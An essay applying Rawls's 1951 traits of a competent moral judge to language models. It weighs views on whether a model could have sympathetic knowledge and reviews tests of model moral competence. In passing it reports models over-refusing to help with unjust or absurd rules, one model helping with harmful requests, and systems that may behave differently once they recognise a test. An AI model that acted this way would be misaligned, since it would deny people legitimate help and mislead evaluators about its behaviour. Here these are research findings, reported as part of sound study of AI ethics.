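# Rawls's Four Traits of a Competent Moral Judge Applied to Language Models

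## What Rawls required of a competent moral judge

In *Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics*, John Rawls (1951) described the kind of person whose moral judgments a theory of ethics should start from. He called this person a competent moral judge and named four required traits: intelligence, factual knowledge, reasonableness, and a sympathetic knowledge of the human interests in conflict. Rawls was writing about people, but his list can also help us assess whether language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, are fit to answer the moral questions people now ask them. He says how each trait shows itself, so we can ask whether a model could have that trait and how we would find out. A model might have some of the traits and lack others. Sympathetic knowledge looks the hardest for a model to have, because Rawls explains it partly through the judge's own experience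 of human goods and the care a judge would give to his own interests, and a language model seems to have neither.

The paper was Rawls's first published article and grew out of his 1950 doctoral dissertation, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *John Rawls (1921—2002)*. Positivism dominated philosophy at the time and left moral philosophers little to do beyond analysing the meaning of moral words, according to *The Defence of Utilitarianism in Early Rawls* (Mäkinen and Kakkuri-Knuuttila, 2013). Rawls answered the positivists on their own terms. He proposed to study ethics the way logicians were then studying inductive reasoning, by collecting good instances of it and looking for the rules they follow.

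### What the judges are for

*Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics* uses the verdicts of competent judges as its data. A judge looks at a conflict between people and decides whose interest should come first. The verdict, which Rawls calls a considered judgment, states which interest takes precedence given the facts and the competing interests, but gives no reasons. The philosopher then looks for an "explication", a set of general principles that would lead any competent person who applied them deliberately to the same verdict in each case. If the principles do this, there is a first reason to accept them. Rawls adds further tests, such as whether competent judges come to accept the principles after open discussion and whether the principles can settle questions that used to divide people, but the whole method depends on having picked the right judges.

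Rawls counts a competent judge's judgment only if it meets further conditions. It must concern an actual conflict and follow a careful inquiry and a fair hearing for everyone involved. The judge must neither gain nor suffer from the outcome, and must feel certain of the judgment without having consciously applied ethical principles to reach it. The judgment must also match what other competent judges have decided in similar cases.

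Alican (2017), in *Rawls's Justification Model for Ethics*, criticizes the demand for agreement among judges, arguing that competent judges will agree mainly on things that nobody needed a procedure to settle. They will all condemn parents who hire assassins to get their children out of the house, but they will not all agree about abortion, the kind of question for which people want moral principles. If Alican is right, Rawls's method achieves less than Rawls hoped. The objection does not affect his description of a good judge, however, because it concerns what one can build on the judges' verdicts.

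### Interests, and a quarrel between housemates

In the 1951 paper, Rawls uses "interest" more broadly than people ordinarily do, to mean "any need, want, or liking for some good". Goods include physical things such as food and houses, activities such as study, art and company, and whatever helps people produce or enjoy either. He asks the reader to picture each interest as a claim that someone brings before an ethical court of competent judges, asking to have some thing or do some activity. A problem of justice arises when anyone could reasonably foresee that satisfying one person's claim will interfere with satisfying another's.

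Suppose two people share a rented house with thin walls. One works nights in a hospital laundry, gets home at seven in the morning and has to sleep from eight until four. The other is a violinist who has an orchestral audition in three weeks and needs about four hours of practice a day. She teaches from half past four until nine in the evening, and the lease forbids music after nine, so nearly all the hours in which she can play are hours in which he has to sleep. She cannot easily afford a practice room. A practice mute, which clips onto the violin's bridge, would spare him some of the noise, but it would also keep her from hearing the tone on which the orchestra will judge her. Each has asked the other to give way.

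His interest is a need, and he claims quiet from eight until four. Hers is a want, and she claims permission to play during some of those hours. Playing is also her means to a further good, the job. No verdict on their quarrel can strictly be a considered judgment, because Rawls excludes hypothetical cases and this one is invented. But it resembles the cases he preferred, which are not especially difficult and come up in ordinary life, and it is enough to show what each of the four traits requires of a judge.

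### The four traits

**Intelligence.** In *Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics*, Rawls says we may think of intelligence as the ability that intelligence tests try to measure. He requires only normal intelligence of a competent judge, because he assumes that normally intelligent people have moral insight as much as brilliant people do. The housemates' judge has to keep two timetables in mind, see where they conflict and work out which rearrangements are possible. Further intellectual ability, such as being able to prove theorems, would not give the judge better standing in the matter.

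**Factual knowledge.** A competent judge knows what an average intelligent person can reasonably be expected to know about the world and the usual consequences of common actions. In the housemates' case, that would include knowing that people who go short of sleep for weeks make mistakes at work, and that a musician who stops practising before an audition will probably play worse. Rawls also requires the judge to know the particular facts of each case, which a judge can learn only by asking or looking. Here they include the date of the audition, how far the sound carries, and what the lease says about evenings. Rawls separates both kinds of factual knowledge from sympathetic knowledge. Someone could know the figures on shift work and sleep without much grasp of what a lost day's sleep means to the person who loses it.

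**Reasonableness.** Rawls gives four tests for this trait. First, a reasonable person is willing to decide what to believe by the criteria of inductive logic, the ordinary standards for drawing conclusions from evidence. If the violinist claims that nobody can hear her upstairs, a reasonable judge goes upstairs and listens. Second, when faced with a moral question, a reasonable person is disposed to look for reasons for and against each possible course of action, including those that neither party has proposed. Third, a reasonable person has an open mind. They may start with an opinion, but they stay willing to reconsider it when discussion brings up new evidence or reasons.

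The last test of reasonableness is whether a person knows, or at least tries to know, their own emotional, intellectual and moral predilections and makes a conscientious effort to allow for them. In the housemates' case, a judge who loves chamber music, or who once lived below a drummer, would need to allow for that. Rawls describes two mistakes people make about bias. One is to overlook that it still affects their judgment even when they sincerely try to cancel it. The other is to become fatalistic and give in to it, in the belief that it will decide the matter sooner or later anyway.

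Rawls describes all four tests in terms of willingness, disposition, desire and effort. These words describe how a person generally approaches a question, so an observer would learn rather little from a single well-argued answer.

The judge must have **sympathetic knowledge** of the interests in conflict, which means understanding them more nearly as the people who hold them do. Rawls gives three tests for this trait but doesn't name them, so the names below are only for convenience.

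Under the *direct experience test*, a judge knows an interest by having personally experienced the good it stands for. Someone who has worked nights, for example, knows what the laundry worker is asking for. The more interests a judge can appreciate from experience, the more fully they meet the test. As Rawls says, nobody can meet it completely, because no life is long or varied enough to contain every human interest.

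The *imagination test* covers interests the judge has not experienced herself. Rawls requires her to be able to appraise such an interest "by means of an imaginative experience of it". She may not treat her own preferences as necessarily showing what an interest is worth. She must be "both able and anxious" to find out what it means to those who have it, and must weigh it accordingly. For example, a judge who has never cared for music fails the test if she concludes that three weeks without practice are no great loss. To pass, she must work out what the audition means to someone who has been preparing for it since childhood, and take that into account.

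The *equal care test* applies to all the interests together. The judge imagines them all, along with the facts, and appraises each as carefully as if it were the judge's own. Rawls then asks what the judge would think just if each interest were as fully the judge's own as it is in fact someone else's. Philosophers could dispute what this last step requires, and whether a judge with no interests of its own could take it at all.

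Sympathetic knowledge is only partly a kind of knowledge. The imagination test requires a judge who is anxious to understand, and the equal care test requires one with "the capacity and the desire" to consider everyone. Someone who read other people's wants accurately but used this only to sell them things would fail, because they would have the capacity without the desire. Rawls also leaves open how much imagination can make up for missing experience. Lacking one experience doesn't disqualify a judge, since everybody lacks some. But Rawls had little reason in 1951 to consider a judge who had never experienced any of the goods in question in any case, and he does not discuss one.

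### Why Rawls chose traits and not verdicts

In *Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics*, Rawls concedes that his tests for a competent judge are vague. He asks for each trait only "to a certain requisite degree", and he expects any group to include some people whom nobody could classify as competent or not. This does not worry him much, because in everyday life people recognise the type he has in mind, call such persons reasonable or impartial, and want them as judges when their own interests are at stake. He counts as competent only those who pass the tests beyond reasonable doubt. Language models may well produce many borderline cases, but on Rawls's view such cases do not show that the definition has failed.

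Rawls is much stricter in requiring that competent judges not be defined by the verdicts they reach or the principles they hold. One ground for accepting a moral principle is that competent judges seem to follow it without having it in mind. If someone testing the principle that needs come before wants counted as competent only those judges who side with the laundry worker because sleep is a need, the judges would support the principle unanimously. Their support would not be evidence for it, since the selection had guaranteed the result. Mäkinen and Kakkuri-Knuuttila see the objectivity of the whole method in this feature, which lets an investigator check whether a person has the traits without looking at how that person decides. Under the same rule, a high score for giving approved answers to moral questions would not make a language model a competent judge in Rawls's sense, and unpopular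 answers alone would not disqualify it.

Rawls may not keep to his own rule, because the equal care test comes close to a moral principle. A person who gives every interest the care due to their own already has an impartial outlook. Two of the principles of justice Rawls later proposes in the same paper are that all claims should face the same standards and that every claim deserves satisfaction unless there is a reason against it. A judge who passes the equal care test will probably find both appealing. Alican suspects a broader problem, observing that each method Rawls devised over his career ended up supporting Rawls's own liberal views, though he grants that the evidence for a rigged procedure is not conclusive. The problem seems limited for the equal care test, because the test governs how carefully a judge considers each interest and leaves the outcome open. Two judges could give both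 housemates the same care and still disagree about who should give way.

Rawls chose these traits because he thinks experience shows them to be necessary for expecting that a person may come to know something. Intelligence and knowledge help in every inquiry. A good investigator also needs the habits of mind that make up reasonableness, which Rawls calls intellectual virtues. The habits and capacities that go with sympathetic knowledge play the same role in moral questions, because he believes fair decisions depend on them. He calls them "virtues of moral insight" but adds that they do not settle what moral insight is, or even whether it exists. If it does exist, he thinks it is most likely to appear under these conditions.

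He contrasts this with what he calls ideology, which reserves the knowledge of truth and justice for some race, social class or institution. The features that qualify a judge under an ideology have no known connection with coming to know anything. Rawls says the traits he requires can and often do belong in some degree to "men everywhere". These passages can support opposite conclusions about language models. If only a connection with knowing matters, it is hard to see why a judge should need a human body, unless one of the traits requires it. But the definition begins with the words "All those persons", and Rawls describes intelligence and knowledge as capacities and achievements but reasonableness as a matter of virtue. Many people who would accept that a program has capacities would hesitate to call it virtuous.

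### What became of the judges by 1971

Rawls later dropped the class of competent judges. In the revised edition of *A Theory of Justice*, first published in 1971, Rawls (1999) says in a note to section 9 that he is following the general point of view of his 1951 paper. But the section has no panel of judges and no list of four traits. It assumes that each person beyond a certain age, given enough intellectual capacity and normal social circumstances, develops a sense of justice. Rawls now screens the judgments, setting aside those that people make hesitantly, when they are upset or frightened, or when they stand to gain from the outcome. He presumes that the person judging has the ability, the opportunity and the desire to reach a correct decision, and he says that for the purposes of the book "the views of the reader and the author are the only ones that count."

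Considered judgments also lost some of their authority. In 1951 Rawls already allowed that a good principle might occasionally persuade people to give up a judgment that conflicted with it. By 1971 this give and take had become central to his method, which aimed at reflective equilibrium, a state in which a person has adjusted principles and judgments to each other until they agree. Mikhail (2011), in *Rawls' Concept of Reflective Equilibrium and Its Original Function*, warns against reading the later account back into the earlier one, because they differ in much more than terminology. Neither account, however, requires a considered judgment to be correct. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* points out that considered judgments have no prescribed content, so a person with the ability, opportunity and desire to judge well may still reach a grossly mistaken verdict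 and feel sure of it.

Sympathetic knowledge has no obvious successor in section 9. Part of its role seems to have moved to the original position, a thought experiment elsewhere in the book in which imaginary parties choose principles for their society without knowing who they will be in it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Rawls's claim that this ignorance, combined with the assumption that each party cares only about its own share, is morally roughly equivalent to universal benevolence. If so, the setup of the choice in 1971 provides the impartiality that the 1951 judge had to achieve through imagination. In Rawls's later writings, on Alican's reading, "reasonable persons" take over the judges' role. None of these later figures comes with a set of separate tests, so the 1951 list remains more useful for examining an unfamiliar kind of candidate.

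### The candidate

A language model is a neural network, in effect a very large mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers. Its developers first train it to predict text. The network assigns a probability to each fragment that might come next in a piece of writing, and the training procedure adjusts the numbers slightly so that the fragment that did come next would have received a higher probability. Developers repeat this over an enormous quantity of books, web pages and other writing. The resulting model can continue almost any text but has no settled way of answering questions. It acquires one in post-training, when developers train it further on sample answers, on ratings of rival answers by people or other models, and on tasks whose results a computer can check. Post-training shapes how the model answers and what it favours, including on moral questions. When somebody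 describes the two housemates to a finished model and asks who should give way, the model produces its reply one fragment at a time, often after a long passage of preliminary working. It has no body and had no childhood, and it has never come home from a night shift or waited outside an audition room, though its training text includes many people's accounts of both. Some models also process pictures and sound, and some products store notes between conversations, but these features fall far short of the experience of living a life.

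## Three views on whether a language model could qualify

Rawls's list allows at least three answers. On the capacity view, the traits are abilities and dispositions that show in conduct, so a model could in principle have all four. On the three-trait view, a model could be intelligent, well informed and reasonable but could not have sympathetic knowledge. On the person view, only persons who live with their judgments and answer for them can be moral judges, however well anything else performs. The writers discussed below wrote about other problems, such as the moral status of machines, empathy in medicine, and the faults of one program. None of them applies the 1951 list to language models trait by trait, so the three labels only group their arguments by the answer they support.

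### The capacity view

The capacity view starts from the wording of *Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics*. Rawls writes that certain tests "evidence" a judge's reasonableness, and he introduces the tests of sympathetic knowledge in the same way. He does not use the word for the other two traits, but he treats them just as practically, so an examiner has something to look for in each case. His method also does not depend on whether a competent judge's verdicts come from an intuition of special moral properties, from feeling, or from attitudes with psychological and social causes. The causes he mentions are all human, but a holder of the capacity view can ask why a neural network should be a worse cause than an upbringing.

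However, a model could show evidence of a trait without having it. Rawls describes reasonableness and sympathetic knowledge partly in terms of desire and effort, so the capacity view needs an account of desire that a machine could satisfy.

*Artificial Persons* (Howells-Whitaker and Lazar, 2026) offers one view, based on Rawls's late book *Political Liberalism*. In that book, Rawls counts anyone with two "moral powers" as a person: the capacity for a sense of justice and the capacity for a conception of one's own good. A sense of justice includes understanding principles of justice, applying them, and having an effective desire to act *from* them, not merely in accordance with them. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar argue that neither power requires sentience, the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad. Understanding and applying principles look like cognitive tasks. It is harder to show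 that a machine without feelings could act from them, because doing so seems to depend on having the right motive.

They answer that Rawls meant the requirement to rule out citizens who keep to fair terms while it suits them and would abandon those terms once the balance of power shifted. On this reading, the trouble with such citizens is that nobody can count on them, however warmly they comply. A citizen acts from justice if they would keep acting justly across the full range of political circumstances, including those where injustice would benefit them, and a system that felt nothing could meet that condition.

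Howells-Whitaker and Lazar add that the condition is easier to check in a machine than in a person. Kant thought that people cannot be certain even of their own motives. An experimenter can run the same vote many times with an artificial system, sometimes in the majority and sometimes in the minority, and see whether it keeps to the same principles. Researchers can also intervene on the network's internal activity to find out whether a principle contributes to the decision. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar mention, but set aside, the complication that a capable system may recognise a test and behave differently in it.

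Applied to Rawls's 1951 paper, this argument treats the judge's "desire" to consider every interest as a reliable disposition to do so. A model would have that desire if it asked about the laundry worker's sleep even when the violinist was the user, when she had not mentioned his job, and when agreeing with her would have pleased her more.

The argument may not fully apply to the 1951 paper. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar expect some of their reasoning to fail even for *A Theory of Justice*, because it relies on Rawls's later aim of keeping controversial doctrines about the mind out of politics. Their point about the requirement's purpose does not seem to rely on that aim, but the 1951 requirement has a different purpose. *Political Liberalism* requires citizens whose compliance others can count on, while the 1951 paper requires judges who notice what matters to people, and reliability is only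 part of that. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar would also accept a system made reliable by separate software that intercepts its unacceptable proposals. Such a filter might well improve the verdicts, but it would be odd to call a judge caring because somebody else had blocked her careless ones.

They think today's systems lack both moral powers. They doubt that a language model on its own could ever have these powers, and expect that developers would have to build them in deliberately.

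Neuman (2026), in *Justice After Identity*, suggests that a model might even start with an advantage over human judges. In Rawls's original position, people choose principles without knowing who they are. Real people cannot do this, because a wealthy person who imagines not knowing their wealth still reasons from a lifetime of having it. A language model has no class, nationality or childhood to forget, yet its training text contains the standpoints of an enormous number of people. Neuman thinks a model might approach impartiality by accumulating identities, whereas Rawls tried to reach it by removing them. He calls the result a "view from everywhere". An ordinary chatbot also owns no property, supports no family and holds no office, and it has no personal stake in the housemates' quarrel.

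Neuman is careful about how much this would prove. He lists four explanations for answers that look impartial:

1. The model applies principles in the same way whoever the parties are.
2. It produces a statistical compromise among the positions in its training text.
3. It reproduces the norms of the educated, English-speaking professions that write so much of that text.
4. Post-training has rewarded the language of fairness and inclusion.

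Only the first would give the capacity view much support, and all four can produce similar prose. Neuman proposes experiments to distinguish them. In his abstract he promises data, but the draft contains no results, so his thesis is still a hypothesis. He also expects the advantage to shrink if models become agents with memory and long-term objectives, because an agent with a continuing role in an organisation may become another interested party.

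*Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?*, an essay by the philosopher Seth Lazar for the Cosmos Institute, provides some evidence about present models. Lazar also co-wrote *Artificial Persons*, so the two works are not independent support for the view. He describes a series of experiments by his research group. In an early one, with only twelve cases, people compared moral analyses by models and humans without knowing which were which, and rated the models' at least as highly. Adding irrelevant detail to the cases made the models do worse relative to the humans. In a later experiment with 1,000 cases, distracting material had little effect on which morally relevant features the models identified, though Lazar acknowledges that the test may have been too easy to tell good models apart.

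Another experiment used MoReBench, a benchmark that marks analyses of moral cases against detailed criteria written by philosophers. The best models had scored about 60 to 70 per cent. Lazar and his colleague Menghang Zhu thought these scores hard to interpret because nobody had measured how people would do. They asked models to write the criteria instead, as the philosophers had, and performance under the same scoring method rose as high as 89 per cent. Lazar concludes that reasoning well about a single written case is "either solved or solvable".

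His other results are less favourable. Lazar separates recognising which reasons apply from being disposed to act on them, and says his group has mostly studied recognition. When the group asked models for help getting round unjust, illegitimate or absurd rules, OpenAI's GPT models refused at a high rate, nearly as often as when the rules deserved obedience. xAI's Grok instead helped with many plainly harmful requests. Claude and Gemini distinguished the cases noticeably better. Another study tested whether models' preferences were coherent. The researchers wrote seven versions of an outcome, each better than the last, and checked whether a model more often chose the better versions over a fixed alternative. The best models scored between 70 and 80 per cent, compared with 10 per cent for a model without post-training, but Lazar had expected higher scores.

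These weaker results matter more to the capacity view than the strong ones, because the view assumes that a trait such as care consists in what its possessor reliably does. A model that weighed the laundry worker's sleep carefully in an examination, but ignored it when a paying customer wanted to play the violin, would fail by that standard. A defender of the view can blame the training, as Lazar does for the indiscriminate refusals, and expect later models to improve. Some model could then still have all four traits, but this would become much harder to believe if such failures persisted through several generations of training aimed at removing them.

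### The three-trait view

The opposing case starts from Neuman's concession that models have no direct experience of hunger, humiliation, dependency, discrimination, embodiment or mortality, and that a model may know descriptions of suffering without understanding suffering as a lived condition. For someone who holds the three-trait view, this settles the matter, because the model has never been tired, though it can learn the facts about shift work and reason about the two timetables.

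The clearest defenders of this view write about artificial empathy. *Considering the Role of Human Empathy in AI-Driven Therapy* divides empathy into three parts. Cognitive empathy is recognising and understanding what another person feels. Emotional empathy is sharing the feeling while still distinguishing oneself from the other person. Motivational empathy is concern for the other person's welfare and readiness to act on it. The paper predicts that AI will probably recognise emotional states quite well, but denies that AI in its current form has emotional or motivational empathy. On this view, a reply that seems to share someone's sorrow is untruthful, however eloquent, because the system does not share that sorrow.

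These parts match Rawls's three tests only loosely. Recognising feelings is part of what the imagination test requires. Rawls never plainly says the judge must share the feelings, although his phrase "imaginative experience" comes close. Concern fits best, because Rawls's judge must want to understand. The three-trait view therefore has two separate grounds, that a model has lived through nothing and that it cares about nothing. One of these might be false of a model even if the other is true.

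The second ground causes the view some difficulty because reasonableness, on Rawls's account, also takes desire and effort. Anyone who denies that a model can have the desire that sympathetic knowledge requires has to explain how it can have the desire that reasonableness requires. Without that explanation, the view leaves the model with only two traits, intelligence and factual knowledge. The ground of missing experience does not have this problem, because Rawls mentions lived experience only under sympathetic knowledge.

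Holders of the view also differ on whether the obstacle is permanent. The therapy paper discusses only current AI. Perry (2023) claims permanence in her title, *AI will never convey the essence of human empathy*. According to *Why care resists coding*, Montemayor and co-authors argue that empathy is a limit in principle for medical AI. *Why care resists coding* approaches medicine through care ethics, a tradition that starts from people's vulnerability and need for one another. On that approach, a simulation can copy the surface of empathy and still lack its moral basis, since caring for someone requires an embodied response to their vulnerability. The paper also cites work on the dangers of human empathy, including projection, where people read their own feelings into someone else. Rawls guards against the same mistake by forbidding judges to measure an interest by their own preferences.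 A violinist judging the case would easily share the musician's anxiety, but that might not make her a better judge.

According to *Empathy in AI for Health and Care Settings*, the claim that AI cannot be empathic because it cannot feel sets a stricter standard than health care usually applies. Health care mostly defines empathy as understanding a patient's feelings and communicating that understanding, and AI systems could plausibly do both. This only partly supports the capacity view, because Rawls also requires concern.

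People do seem to want more than the right words. The Hebrew University of Jerusalem's *Why Human Empathy Still Matters in the Age of AI* describes nine studies that Anat Perry, the author of the 2023 article, led with over 6,000 participants. Participants found the same AI-generated replies more supportive and caring when they believed a human had written them. Because the words were the same, the difference cannot show that the AI understood less. It reflects what people value in someone who comforts them, and they may want something else from a judge. The laundry worker might like sympathy from a friend, but he chiefly needs whoever decides the quarrel to estimate correctly what losing his sleep would do to him.

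The first ground for the three-trait view depends on the assumption that nobody can grasp what an interest means without having lived something like it. A model would be evidence against this if it appraised interests as accurately as the people who hold them, including interests people have written very little about, where it could not simply repeat their accounts. Such accuracy would not count against the second ground, because a model could judge perfectly what everyone wanted and still be indifferent to all of it. Whether any conduct could prove that it was not indifferent depends on whether one accepts Howells-Whitaker and Lazar's account of desire.

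### The person view

Defenders of the person view think the discussion so far has left out what a judge is. In *A Word on Machine Ethics*, Talat, Blix and colleagues (2021) argue against Delphi, a program trained on a large collection of crowd workers' judgments about everyday situations. A user typed in an action and Delphi returned a short verdict. For example, it returned "It's bad" for drinking soy milk despite a soy allergy, which Talat and colleagues point out is not a moral matter.

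Their deeper objection is to the method of averaging opinions. Averaging many guesses works well for the weight of an ox, their example, because the ox has a weight that a scale can measure. Morality has no such measure, and an average of moral opinions tends to reproduce whatever the majority currently accepts, as majorities once accepted slavery. Societies have changed their moral outlook through debate and dissent. Talat and colleagues infer that people must have a right to contest moral judgments, and that whoever issues such judgments must be able to take part in the debate. Taking part requires agency, which they think language models lack.

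The other half of their case is about accountability. Each crowd worker made a judgment and could, in principle, answer for it. The trained model recombines those judgments into verdicts on new situations, and the workers neither control those verdicts nor know about them. The result looks like common sense, but no particular person holds it. Talat and colleagues write that "we hold agents accountable for their deeds, not machines for their operations", and they deny that moral judgments are inherently useful without a way to hold an agent to account.

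Part of this criticism is out of date. Delphi gave verdicts without hearing arguments, whereas a user can now argue with a chatbot for an hour and often get it to reconsider. But winning such an argument normally changes only that conversation, and the next user gets the same model until its developers change it. The point about accountability has held up better, because a chatbot that gave the housemates bad advice can apologise fluently without losing anything by it.

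Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) add, in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, that human moral decisions affect the lives of those who make them, which would not be true of a hypothetical "moral" language model. A neighbour who took the violinist's side, for example, would go on meeting the laundry worker on the stairs, and would probably think harder about the case for that reason. The paper's remark is a single sentence in an argument that good answers do not establish moral understanding. Freire, Nahon and colleagues also consider reserving the term "moral competence" for agents capable of evaluation, motivation, responsibility and concern for others, and conclude that current models would not have it.

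The capacity view can reply that Rawls's list contains neither accountability nor stakes. His conditions for a considered judgment even require that the judge neither gain nor suffer from the outcome because, he says, fear and partiality are known obstacles to justice. On these terms the neighbour on the stairs is a doubtful judge, and a chatbot with nothing to fear from either housemate seems better placed. The capacity view can also cite Rawls's complaint about ideologies. If being a person has no known connection with coming to know anything, a rule that only persons may judge seems open to the same complaint.

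Defenders of the person view can answer that Rawls took persons for granted. His definition begins "All those persons", and a list of requirements usually leaves out traits that every candidate already has. Rawls protects the judge from the consequences of one verdict, but she has taken the blame and lived with the result in other cases, and she brings that experience with her. His procedure also needs judges who can criticise proposed principles in open discussion and come to accept them freely.

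Given this rejoinder, we cannot read Rawls's silence as permission, but it does not follow that a judge must be accountable. To show that, defenders of the person view need to connect accountability to knowing. They could argue that people who have to answer for their judgments discover their mistakes and learn from them. Evidence could refute this claim if judges who never answer for their verdicts turned out to do as well as those who do. Defenders could instead treat answerability as part of what the word "judge" means. No finding could refute that version, but it concerns who has the authority to decide, not who is competent. Rawls wanted verdicts as data, and a judge's considered judgments would still serve that purpose after her death, when nobody can call her to account.

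Many of Talat and colleagues' worries concern authority. They cite European law, which gives people a right to challenge automated decisions that affect their rights, and they would prefer that models mainly assist the people who decide. Neuman is far more hopeful about models but also limits them to advising, because a model's recommendation cannot make a policy legitimate. A model could be competent in Rawls's sense and still lack the authority to settle the housemates' quarrel unless both had asked it to.

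The person view need not exclude machines forever, either. If Howells-Whitaker and Lazar are right, a system with both moral powers would be a person in the sense Rawls used in *Political Liberalism*. It would have a conception of its own good, and others would owe it a justification for how they treated it. Their view and the person view would then disagree more about what it takes to be a person than about what a judge must be.

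### Where the views divide

The views disagree on four questions, the most general of which is what counts as evidence that a model has a trait. The capacity view accepts the model's conduct as evidence, provided that the conduct persists when circumstances change. Its opponents reply that conduct that would show care in a person may have a different cause in a model, as three of Neuman's four explanations of apparent impartiality illustrate.

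A second disagreement concerns tests designed for people. When a person does well on an intelligence test, we infer abilities it did not directly test, because those abilities tend to go together in people. They may not in a system trained on a large part of the internet, possibly including the test itself. This problem affects even the traits that supporters of the three-trait view are willing to grant.

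Sympathetic knowledge raises the other two questions. Rawls allows a judge to fill gaps in experience with imagination, and the capacity and three-trait views disagree about whether imagination could be enough for a judge with no experience at all. They also disagree about what equal care requires. On the capacity view, a model gives equal care if it considers the laundry worker's sleep and the violinist's practice equally thoroughly. On the other two views, the equal care test assumes a judge who already knows what it is to have something at stake, and an equally thorough model might only be equally detached from both housemates.

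## What counts as evidence that a model has a trait

The easiest way to test a model is to give it a thousand moral cases and see how often its answers match people's. Even a very high score cannot show that the model is a competent judge, because Rawls rules out defining competent judges by their verdicts. A model with all four traits would probably agree with most people about easy cases, but a model with none of them might too, if it had learned which answers people usually give.

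### Matching the crowd

Delphi, the program that Talat and colleagues criticised, is an early example of such a test, and its developers cited Rawls. In *Can Machines Learn Morality?*, Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2021) trained an existing language model on part of a collection of 1.7 million crowdsourced judgments, then tested it on examples it had not seen. Delphi predicted the crowd's judgment 92.8 per cent of the time, compared with 60.2 per cent for GPT-3, then OpenAI's general language model.

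Jiang and colleagues took their theoretical framework for Delphi from Rawls. They describe his 1951 procedure as a bottom-up method that finds patterns in human ethics by crowdsourcing the moral opinions of a wide variety of people. In their account, *A Theory of Justice* later added top-down constraints from theory to correct unjust popular beliefs. Delphi covers only the bottom-up part, and they call it a first step.

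In *Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics*, Rawls wants judgments from many competent judges on many kinds of case, because he expects their individual predilections to cancel out. Calling this crowdsourcing has some basis in the text, but it leaves out the requirement that the judges be competent, so someone who never considers what a thing means to other people counts for as much as someone who does. It also leaves out the careful inquiry and the fair hearing. Given only the words "practising the violin while a housemate is asleep", most people would probably answer that it is rude, without having heard about the audition or the lease.

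Delphi's 92.8 per cent measures how well it predicted one crowd's moral judgments. Jiang and colleagues partly accept this, since they call Delphi a descriptive model and report that it is biased and inconsistent. GPT-3's lower score is no better as evidence about the traits, because a competent judge might also predict this crowd less well than Delphi did.

Some of the examples in the paper are more informative than the scores. Delphi called mowing the lawn late at night rude, but accepted it if the neighbours could not hear the noise or if the person lived in the middle of nowhere. The verdict changed when nobody's sleep was at risk, as it should if the neighbours' sleep was the reason for it. A few examples chosen by the developers cannot show how consistently Delphi did this, but they suggest a better test, in which researchers change the case and see whether the answer changes for a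 good reason.

Some later tests rely less on matching verdicts. *MoReBench* (Handoko, Siegel and Lee, 2026) assesses a model's reasoning, and *Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025) assesses moral competence along several dimensions.

### Moral performance and moral competence

In a 2026 *Nature* paper, Haas and co-authors from Google DeepMind and several universities describe what a score like Delphi's leaves out (summarised in UAB Reporter, 2026). They distinguish moral performance, which is producing morally appropriate answers, from moral competence, which is producing them on the basis of morally relevant considerations. Co-author Joshua May, a philosopher at the University of Alabama at Birmingham, says that many ordinary people prefer an AI's ethical reasoning to human reasoning, even to that of the *New York Times* ethics column, and that this has led many researchers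 to credit models with moral expertise. He replies that a model can perform well without understanding.

Suppose one model sides with the laundry worker because its training text usually condemns noisy neighbours, and another because it has weighed his need for sleep. If the worker then moves to day shifts and is out of the house until five, the second model will accept the violinist's practising, but the first may still condemn it. Haas and co-authors think proof of competence is likely to be the best evidence that a model will perform reliably at scale, and people would want that evidence before relying on a model to allocate organs for transplant.

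Competence is difficult to prove, partly because models' training text includes moral test questions written by experts and commentary on the answers, so a good answer may come from memory. Haas and co-authors recommend new questions that also make it hard to guess which answer the examiner wants. One of their questions involves artificial insemination and a father who becomes his own half-brother, a case that few models can have encountered in training.

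The problem is worse for tests that psychologists designed for people. According to MINT Lab's *Language Model Moral Competence*, adapting such tests is the dominant approach. For example, *Evaluating ChatGPT's moral competence in health care-related ethical problems* describes giving ChatGPT Georg Lind's Moral Competence Test. The test has two dilemmas, one about a doctor and one about two workers, with twelve statements on each. Lind designed it to measure a person's moral competence separately from their opinions, an aim Rawls would have approved of. But a model may well have read about both dilemmas many times.

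New dilemmas would remove that advantage, but human tests have two further weaknesses when used on models. May points out that their designers were looking for human biases and errors, and a model may make different ones. A model may also have one ability without another that usually accompanies it in people. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar warn in *Beyond Verdicts* that a model's grasp of moral concepts does not predict whether its behaviour will conform to them. People also sometimes act against their own moral judgment, but we know from long experience of other people roughly how far to trust someone who reasons well. We have much less experience with models, and what we learn about one may not hold for the next. Researchers therefore need to test each ability directly rather than infer one from another.

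Models can also change their answers for reasons that have nothing to do with morality. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that answers depended heavily on details such as whether the options were labeled "Case 1" and "Case 2" or "(A)" and "(B)". They concluded that earlier findings about the moral judgments of language models "cannot be upheld". Haas and co-authors cite a case in which models gave opposite answers to the same question depending on whether it was multiple-choice or asked for a brief reply in their own words. They want researchers to test models on each scenario in several wordings and formats. Similarly, Rawls does not count a judgment as considered if competent judges decide similar cases differently from one day to the next.

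However, a competent judge's answer should change when the morally relevant details of a case change. Lying to one's spouse is usually wrong but usually acceptable when planning a surprise party, and the day of the week makes no difference. Haas and co-authors propose writing each test question with replaceable details, some morally relevant and some not, to see which change the model's answer. Rawls draws the same distinction. When several people claim a share of some food, he says, their need for it is relevant and the number of letters in their surnames is not.

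The last difficulty Haas and co-authors raise is moral pluralism, since moral norms vary between cultures and areas of life. They do not think a clever test can remove the problem, and they suggest that a global effort to develop tests for particular cultures may be necessary. Pluralism is less of a threat to Rawls's list, because two judges can have all four traits and still disagree. Their disagreement would reduce the number of verdicts that qualify as considered judgments but would not disqualify either judge. Pluralism does make it harder to say which details are relevant, because people disagree about, for example, how much family ties should count.

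May does not believe that current systems have moral competence, though he thinks future ones might.

### What researchers have tested so far

Snoswell and colleagues surveyed 69 papers from 2020 to mid-2025 that tested the moral competence of language models. They found that the number of such papers was doubling about every 14 months, but that most tested similar things.

| What the study did | Papers (of 69) |
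|---|---|
| Asked the model for verdicts | 68 |
| Compared verdicts with a reference answer | 52 |
| Asked the model to justify its verdicts | 33 |
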